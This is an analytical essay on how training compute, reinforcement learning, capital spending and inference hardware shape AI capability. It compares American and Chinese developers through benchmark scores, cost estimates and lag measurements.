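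OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. Meta's models gained 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a developer would need almost 300 times the compute to gain 22 points from larger training runs alone.

Reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole gain, though. Epoch AI notes that several changes happened within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more inference compute. Its score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a version that could reason for up to 64,000 tokens before answering. One set of tests that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. Some of the 22 points therefore came from compute that OpenAI uses each time someone runs the model.

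Loss and capability also did not track each other over time. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing when progress on the ECI sped up in April 2024. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but METR found no acceleration of similar size in the ECI.

Anthropic's newest models show how unreliable the conversion from pretraining loss to AECI is. The AECI rose by almost the same amount from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (4.7 points) as from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (4.8 points), although the loss fell by 0.002 in the first step and 0.011 in the second.

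A follower with too few chips for the largest pretraining runs can therefore still gain a lot of capability from reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects developers who agree to limit pretraining to combine smaller base models with more intensive reinforcement learning, and a chip shortage gives a follower the same incentive. Better pretraining still helps, since GPT-4.5 scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. Neither company has said how much compute its reinforcement learning takes, so outsiders can't tell how much a follower would need.

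### What "under 10^26" covers

Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Many of the models took considerably less.

This makes the gap in training compute between leading American and Chinese models look smaller than many had assumed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. A Claude model just under the limit would have taken about ten times as much, and one that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP about three times as much. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a threefold gap corresponds to a lag of about five months.

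However, "most" may exclude the models that matter most for this comparison. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He expects Opus 4.5 to 4.8 to be below that. If he is right, models under 10^26 could have been at the frontier in early 2026, but the strongest models at the end of the year used more.

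Nesov previously guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power. He now thinks Anthropic used about half as many chips, and that each model uses 450 billion parameters per token instead of 650 billion. His earlier guess relied on Anthropic's prices and assumptions about its profit margins and utilisation. Many public estimates for closed models rest on similar reasoning, so they may be equally far off.

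The disclosure may also leave out compute that helped a model indirectly. Nesov suggests that Anthropic could have improved Opus 4.8 by distilling a larger Mythos model. If so, training Opus 4.8 could have taken less than 10^26 FLOP only because Anthropic had already used far more to train Mythos. A follower without a similar model of its own couldn't match Opus 4.8 with the same compute unless it distilled a rival's model.

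Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges it can't see their figures, 凤凰网 reports. This explanation is flattering to Anthropic and can't be confirmed or refuted from the published losses. If he is right, other developers would need more compute to build equally capable models.

Kaplan goes further than the disclosure. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, as AI speeds up research on methods. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. By his argument, a developer short of chips would still be at a disadvantage, but in the research before the final training run rather than in the run itself.

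### Does Anthropic's account contradict the statistics?

Kaplan says that better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capability, whereas Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the Mertens figure covers all of a model's performance above the bottom of the scale, while Kaplan is talking about recent improvement.

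Their data also stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Their exam depends heavily on knowledge, which larger training runs seem to improve more than they improve reasoning.

But the 80 to 90 per cent figure probably comes mainly from errors in the compute estimates, because compute and shared progress contribute almost equally with a more plausible growth rate for frontier compute.

Nesov's correction indicates how large such errors could be. If outsiders overestimate a model's compute by a factor of four, the regression attributes 0.48 of the model's log-odds to compute that the developer never used, which equals about 70 per cent of all the shared progress in the study.

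Anthropic's own scores support Kaplan. The AECI rose by 49 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, in a little over two years. Even if Fable 5.2 took 100 times as much training compute, that would explain only 18 points at 9 points per tenfold increase, or 30 points at 15, the highest estimate of that slope. The rest must come from better methods and data or from more inference compute. This assumes that the AECI and the ECI use the same units, which seems about right because their scores agree closely for older models.

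Under most assumptions, training compute explains less than half of Anthropic's recent progress. But this evidence comes from one unusually successful company, and it doesn't show that a developer with the same training compute and much less research compute would have found the same methods.

### From a dollar to a training run

Capital spending affects a model only indirectly, through several stages at which developers can lose much of its value. Investors and journalists still usually compare developers by their spending.

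Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a new data center. The figures below are illustrative, except for Epoch AI's price for a B300.

| Stage | Assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | 30 per cent of the budget | $7 billion |
| Networking and other equipment | 20 per cent of the budget | $5 billion for chips |
| Chips | $40,000 for each B300 | 125,000 chips, or about 310,000 H100-equivalents |
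| Training for 90 days | 30 per cent utilisation | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Final training run | 15 per cent of the chips | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The company ends up with a training run only slightly larger than Anthropic's 10^26. A competitor with half the budget could match its size by using 30 per cent of its own chips for the run. How companies divide their compute can therefore matter as much as a twofold difference in spending.

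Higher chip prices proportionally reduce the training compute a follower can buy. If it pays twice as much per unit of computing power, because it buys smuggled chips or less efficient domestic ones, each dollar buys half as much. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, this sets the follower back about three and a half months.

A company pays for land and power equipment long before its chips arrive, and then needs months more to train a model, so capital spending in one year mainly affects the models of the next year or two. If the power connection comes six months late, the leader's effective compute will have grown about 3.5-fold in the meantime. A developer that gets its chips running quickly can therefore beat one that spends much more but has to wait.

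Companies that rent their chips report their costs differently from those that buy them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so a large part of the capital spending behind their models appears in other companies' accounts, while Meta buys most of its own. A $10 billion data center that lasts five years costs about $2 billion a year before electricity and staff, so comparing Meta's capital spending with Anthropic's compute spending would overstate how much Meta spends on compute relative to Anthropic.

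### Most compute doesn't go into final training runs

Anthropic's bill for computing power was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, that sum would rent about 5 billion chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform roughly 7 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use 1.4 per cent of that compute and cost about $140 million.

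The calculation is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and pays undisclosed prices. But even if it is wrong by a factor of five, a single run of this size costs only a small part of one quarter's budget. A developer with a twentieth of Anthropic's spending could afford several such runs a year, but it couldn't also run nearly as many experiments or serve nearly as many customers as Anthropic.

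OpenAI divided its compute in a similar way in 2024, the year for which outsiders have the best breakdown. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments, other research and models that OpenAI didn't release, and the rest went into the final training runs of released models.

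These proportions have probably changed, because both companies now have many more paying customers. According to You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. When sales grow quickly, a developer has to move chips from research to serving customers, or buy more chips. A follower with fewer customers can give a larger share of its chips to research, as long as its investors accept the losses.

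In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that developers publish three measures: how they allocate compute, how much of the research AI does itself, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures. It expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down, so those from 2026 may be a poor guide to later years.

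Such accounts omit the information that would best explain why one developer gets more from its chips than another. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. The company evidently believes that competitors lack some of its knowledge and could use it.

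METR estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute. This argument fits Kaplan's view that chips matter most before the final training run.

### Spending and results at the largest developers

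If spending determined capability, the biggest spenders would have the best models. The table shows several developers' highest ECI scores at the end of 2025 and the date of the model that earned each score.

| Developer | Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 |
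| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 |

Meta is the clearest case of a heavy spender that fell behind. It reported capital spending of about $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was less than five points behind the best model. Nine months later, Meta's Maverick scored five points higher than Llama 3.1, but OpenAI's o3 was 14 points ahead of Maverick. At the end of 2025, Meta was 21 points behind Google DeepMind and well behind three Chinese developers that had far less access to advanced chips.

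At 9 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a 21-point gap would correspond to more than 200 times less compute. Meta wasn't short of compute on anything like that scale. Part of its spending supports advertising and recommendations, and much of its 2025 spending couldn't have helped a model released that April, but neither comes close to explaining a 200-fold difference.

More likely, little of Meta's compute went into the model it released. According to Meta, Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third less than DeepSeek-V3's. Meta used much more compute on Behemoth, a far larger model that served as Maverick's teacher, but did not release Behemoth alongside Maverick. Meta also had no full reasoning model to compete with o1 or o3, so it missed much of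 the gain from reinforcement learning.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quickly a newcomer can catch up by buying compute. It started in 2023, and in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, called Colossus, in 122 days by its own account. At about $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $3 billion, less than a tenth of Meta's capital spending that year. Its models rose from 130.4 points for Grok-2 to 147.4 for Grok 4 within a year. When Grok 4 came out, the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, was only 1.3 points ahead, a difference well within the margin of error.

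But xAI sacrificed training efficiency for this speed, since GPT-5 soon matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had a model more than six points ahead of Grok 4. A developer with money and fast construction can get close to the frontier within about two years, but staying there also requires good methods.

Among Chinese developers, company size made little difference to model capability. Alibaba runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. Its best model at the end of 2025 was less than a point ahead of those of the much smaller Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the uncertainty ranges of all three overlap. The three companies shared many published methods, and none could freely buy the best chips. Alibaba's investment also pays for cloud services, which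 may bring it more customers without making its best model more capable.

The three Chinese developers were about nine points behind Google DeepMind. If compute were the only difference, that would mean a tenfold gap in training compute, which is at least the right order of magnitude. The same calculation gives an absurd result for Meta. The compute gap may explain much of why the Chinese developers trail, but it can't explain why some rich American companies do so much better than others.

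Anthropic and OpenAI are more closely matched. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's best model was two ECI points ahead, and in November 2026 Anthropic's best released model was three AECI points ahead. Anthropic's compute spending had been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, so its budget grew by about a third relative to OpenAI's. At 9 points for each tenfold increase, that accounts for only about one point of the five-point shift. Anthropic's choice of test settings may account for some of the remainder, and the rest would have to come from better use of the compute.

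## Deployed systems: the chip gap in how much AI can be run

Benchmark scores compare developers' best models, but they don't reflect how many copies each developer can run. A developer trains a model once and then needs chips for every request the model answers. A chip shortage therefore still limits how many requests a developer can serve after it has caught up in capability.

### How chips limit a running model

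A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole request, which mostly requires fast arithmetic. During decoding, it writes the answer, which mostly requires memory bandwidth because the chips must reread the parameters and the key-value cache for every token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. The rack's memory supplies 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One reading is enough to write a token for every user in a batch, but the rack has to read each user's cache separately. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the batch needs the following times in milliseconds:

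memory time = 869 + 0.5B

arithmetic time = 1.5B

The rack can do both kinds of work at once, so a batch takes as long as the slower one. With 100 users, memory is the limit and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, the two times are equal and the rack writes about 670,000 tokens per second. Adding users beyond that only slows everyone's answers. If each user sends 25,000 tokens, the two times become equal at 130 users.

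Real systems fall short of this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and estimated about 400,000 tokens per second for the rack, even with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead.

A second rack of chips can serve other users without waiting for the first, so total output grows almost in proportion to the number of racks. In training, by contrast, all the chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. A tenfold gap in chips is therefore most likely to produce a tenfold gap in output at the layer of the AI stack where models are run.

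### The "AI workers" argument

RAND argues that total compute matters because of this proportionality. It compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent flagship product, but it can't make many units, and each costs more. Similarly, a country with few chips can concentrate them on one training run and still be unable to supply its economy with AI workers. RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, which didn't happen, but its argument about quantity doesn't depend on that forecast.

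Suppose two developers have equally good models and the same kind of chip, but one has ten times as many chips. The table is based on Epoch AI's estimate of a GB200 rack's output and an assumed speed of 35 tokens per second for each agent. For long requests of 128,000 tokens, output is divided by 40, because Epoch AI's worldwide estimate for short requests is 40 times its estimate for long ones.

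| | Developer with more chips | Developer with fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 chips | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tokens written per second, short requests | 400 million | 40 million |
| Agents at work, short requests | 11 million | 1.1 million |
| Agents at work, long requests | 290,000 | 29,000 |

The smaller developer can turn users away, make them wait or give them a weaker model that needs less computation. The third choice turns a gap in how much AI developers can run into a gap in the capability users get.

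A tenfold gap in agents probably means a smaller gap in economic value, because the developer with fewer agents can give them the most valuable work first. RAND's figure of roughly ten times as much compute in the United States as in China may also be too high. In its own chart, the United States has 77 per cent of the world's compute and China has 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about 7. Neither ratio exactly measures the gap in agents, since chips in one country can serve customers in another.

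### Memory and communication change the ranking

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone can badly misjudge how much AI they can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index's main result is that a GB300 (a B300 in a 72-chip rack) has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic work, although its eight-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

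In agentic work, a model takes many steps, uses tools and must keep a long record of what it has done. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such work now dominates inference traffic, and introduces a test that replays coding sessions of up to a million tokens.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the gap can become so large. Eight H100s in one server have 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 of those, leaving 17.5 per chip for users' caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 per chip after storing one copy of the parameters. Each GB300 therefore has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but 16 times as much room for caches. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so the server can hold 31 of them and the rack about 4,500. Spreading the model over several H100 servers would free memory, but the chips would then have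 to communicate over a slower network. The index also accounts for fast links, giving a chip in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of the same chip in a server of eight.

Larger models widen the gap further. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks produce up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as servers of eight H200s when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. At four bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory in an eight-H200 server. Nvidia's figures are a seller's best cases, but they suggest that a follower with old chips can train a model too large for it to serve cheaply.

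Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Owners of the newest chips got most of the extra growth, so a follower that depends on old Nvidia chips may be further behind in running agents than it is in H100-equivalents.

Huawei's newest chips are better suited to running models. The Ascend 950DT has about half the memory and bandwidth of a GB300, and Huawei plans to connect thousands of them in one system. By the same calculation, each chip in such a system would have about eight times as much room for caches as an H100 in a server of eight, although it does eight-bit arithmetic only half as fast. Tech Buzz China estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 950DT but serves about three times as many tokens. It also expects the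 two chips to use about the same energy per token.

Somala and Bye estimated a 25-fold gap in 2026 output. For inference, the gap would still be about 12-fold if every Huawei chip were a 950DT, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips. The real gap is probably larger, since half of Huawei's chips have slower memory.

Weaker chips fall further behind stronger ones under heavy use. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares two chips, one with 17.9 per cent of the other's computing power. The weaker chip was 7 per cent behind with eight users and 64 per cent behind with 256. This fits Epoch AI's model, in which memory is the limit for small batches and arithmetic is the limit for large ones. A provider short of chips has to serve as many users as possible on each one, and the gap is widest under that load.

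Nvidia's lead also depends on the test. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 beat the GB300 by 4 per cent on AgentX and delivered up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar, though its responses took longer to begin. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's latest chip delivered up to 50 per cent more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on one Qwen model.

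### What DeepSeek's Huawei chips can serve

The best public clue to a Chinese developer's capacity is a leaked transcript of a private session in July 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. Liang says the company's allocation is about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considers equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek then paused a further round of fundraising, reportedly because the leak frustrated Liang, which suggests that the transcript is genuine.

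Tech Buzz China estimated how many tokens those chips could process in a day, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes:

| | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| All chips running V4-Flash, in theory | 24 trillion |
| Mostly V4-Flash, in practice | 11–17 trillion |
| All chips running V4-Pro, in theory | 6.9 trillion |
| All chips running V4-Pro, in practice | 3.1–4.8 trillion |
| Estimated demand from paying customers | 3–10 trillion |

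The practical figures allow for network delays, failures and uneven demand. The demand estimate is based on DeepSeek's estimated revenue and published prices, and leaves out its free chat service. The estimate is also a daily average, but a provider needs enough chips for its busiest hours.

So DeepSeek could probably serve its paying customers with Huawei chips alone if most of them used the smaller model, V4-Flash, but perhaps not if they all used V4-Pro. V4-Flash already handles an estimated 70 per cent of DeepSeek's agentic traffic. Some customers surely choose it because it is cheaper, so its large share doesn't prove that DeepSeek is rationing V4-Pro.

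The fleet is small by world standards. At Liang's conversion rate, it does the work of about 56 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200s and GB300s to fill about 48,000 such racks.

Better use of memory can make up for some missing chips. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on the GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). M4 moves part of its cache from scarce high-bandwidth memory to ordinary solid-state drives. The comparison mainly measures the efficiency of MiniMax's design, because the two chips run different models.

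Nvidia's customers can use the same method. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300s for eight hours at a time. Keeping old context on solid-state drives raised output 3.7-fold, because the chips no longer had to recompute it. WEKA sells such storage, so the figure may be inflated, but even half that gain would be substantial. If everyone adopts the method, much of the original chip gap returns.

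### Shortages and prices

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3, which is the clearest sign of a shortage at a Chinese provider. American companies ration access too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas during peak hours, and estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold. A provider can therefore run short because it has few chips or because demand exceeds what even a large number of chips can supply.

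Prices don't show an obvious chip shortage in China. In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Both models generated about 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost while OpenAI keeps half the price as gross margin. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, probably because it is a larger model. Kimi K2.6 also scored eight points lower on the ECI, so Moonshot may have had to charge less to attract customers. Low prices don't rule out a shortage, since a provider can limit sign-ups instead of charging more.

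Open weights also let any company with enough chips run a model that another company developed. In the WEKA test, for example, a Chinese model ran on American hardware. DeepSeek's small chip fleet therefore limits its own service much more than it limits worldwide use of its models.

### How running capacity feeds back into capability

A developer with spare inference compute can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer. With longer reasoning, DeepSeek's V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks. But longer reasoning takes up more memory, which leaves room for fewer users, so a developer short of chips has to choose between giving better answers and serving more users.

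It can also let the model try a problem many times, if it has a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one developer can afford 10 attempts per problem and another can afford 100:

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
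|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A developer with ten times the compute solves almost ten times as many of the hardest problems, but the advantage is much smaller on easier ones. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less than the table implies. Still, two developers with identical models but different amounts of compute could make very different numbers of discoveries.

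Reinforcement learning extends this effect to later models, because most of its computing time goes into generating possible answers. A developer that can run its model more can therefore produce more training material for the next one. Because this work resembles inference, Huawei's chips are less of a handicap here than in pretraining. Tech Buzz China thinks DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could serve its customers and also handle much of its reinforcement learning. By Tech Buzz China's figures, a fleet that mostly runs V4-Flash would have capacity for between 1 and 14 trillion tokens a day left over after serving paying customers. At the low end of that range, DeepSeek would have to choose between serving users and improving its models.

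The chip gap can also affect model capability through AI research, because RAND's AI workers include some that do research. A developer that can run ten times as many research agents should find new methods faster, though the agents also need compute for their experiments.

### The falling cost of a given capability

However, the cost of a given level of capability is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this decline as faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. The rate varies widely between tasks, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

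If the cost of running agents at a given capability level falls 13-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could match the number and capability of the agents the leader can run today in about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 = 0.9 years). The leader benefits from lower costs too, and by then it could run ten times as many of those agents, or better ones. The follower therefore stays about 11 months behind, and the tenfold gap in quantity remains.

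A follower that can't buy new chips will probably progress more slowly than this. Part of the fall in cost comes from better hardware, and the estimate uses prices, which also fall when providers accept lower profits. Smaller models and better software help with any chip, but only those who have a GB300 get its advantage in agentic work.

Falling costs matter most where a few copies of a model are enough. In a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If costs fall 13-fold a year, each attack would cost about $77 a year later. A shortage of chips hardly restricts an attacker who needs so few copies of a model.

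The amount of AI a country can run still matters for tasks where more workers always help. Stewart reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, if they all run on cheap models. If those agents were split between countries in proportion to compute sold since 2022, about 1.4 billion would run in the United States and 200 million in China.

### What outsiders can't tell about private fleets

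Companies other than the leading developers use much of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, but these are still made from outside the companies. Even Liang's figure covers only the Huawei chips allocated to DeepSeek, not the Nvidia chips it still seems to prefer for its most important training runs.

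Even an exact count of chips would leave their output uncertain. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that companies rarely publish how efficiently they run their models. By Tech Buzz China's estimates, the same Huawei chips can process 3.5 times as many tokens with V4-Flash as with V4-Pro. Total output also depends on how fast each user is served. Nexithon Technologies reports that one system with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips generated 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but only 32 for each user, and the first word took more than nine seconds to arrive for one request in ten. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the whole system produced only 804. An outsider who doesn't know the model, the length of the requests and the speed a provider promises its users could easily misjudge a fleet's capacity by a factor of ten.

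## The gap between American and Chinese models over time

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is the most direct evidence of how the chip gap affects capability. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more when export controls began in October 2022, as Chow (2026) recounts in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* By early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, estimates had fallen to months. In July 2026, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, the lead seemed to be down to weeks.

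The table lists the main measurements. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports the figures from Stanford University's AI Index and the October figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure. The July estimates come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by scaling01, an independent blogger. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports the December figure from Artificial Analysis's index.

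| Date | Source or index | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7 per cent |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, best open-weight against best closed models | 4 or 6 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 per cent |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 | 1 to 2 months on Artificial Analysis's index, 4 to 5 on the ECI |
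| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3 per cent |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 18 points, or 28 per cent |

### How long Chinese developers take to catch up

Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. It treats scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. At the end of 2025 the lag was about eight and a half months, because no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released in April.

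This is a backward-looking lag. scaling01 distinguishes it from the forward-looking lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has recently sped up. For past models it can be read from the scores that Epoch AI has published:

| American model | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Release | Months |
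|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 |

DeepSeek-V2 scored below GPT-4 but within the one-point margin. The lag fell sharply in 2024 and has shown no clear trend since. These scores don't support the popular claim that the lead kept shrinking from years to months to weeks.

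The best open-weight models in early 2026 were mostly Chinese, and the estimate that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI simulated measurement error and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the simulations. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

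Time horizons give a similar picture. Epoch AI lists METR's results for several Chinese models, which can be paired with the American models closest to them:

| Chinese model | Time horizon | Closest American model | Time horizon | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 5 minutes | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 19 minutes | 6 |
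| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 27 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 minutes | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 30 minutes | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 54 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 8 |

Each lag is a rough estimate. Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon could be from 25 to 98 minutes, which would fit a lag of about 7 to 13 months. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

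The gap at a single date looks larger when measured by time horizon than on the ECI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three weeks after Kimi K2 Thinking, had a time horizon of 289 minutes, more than five times as long as Kimi's. It was only 5 points ahead on the ECI, which would normally correspond to about twice the time horizon. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, but the mismatch between the two measures may also mean that Chinese models were further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

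### How 3 per cent and eight months can describe the same models

A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts and how hard the tests are. At the end of 2025, the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0 on the ECI, and the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The gap was 8.7 points, or 5.7 per cent of the American score. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024, so the gap in time was:

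8.7 / 15.5 = 0.56 years, or about 7 months

Epoch AI's other estimate, 14 points a year since September 2024, gives a gap of seven and a half months. The backward-looking method gives eight and a half months, because it counts from the release of a particular model instead of from a smooth trend.

The percentage has no fixed meaning, because the ECI has no true zero. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the same two models would differ by 3.4 per cent but would still be 8.7 points and about seven months apart. Even on the existing scale, a 3 per cent gap at that level would be 4.6 points, or three and a half months.

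Percentages from ordinary tests have a different problem, which is clear in CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
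| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

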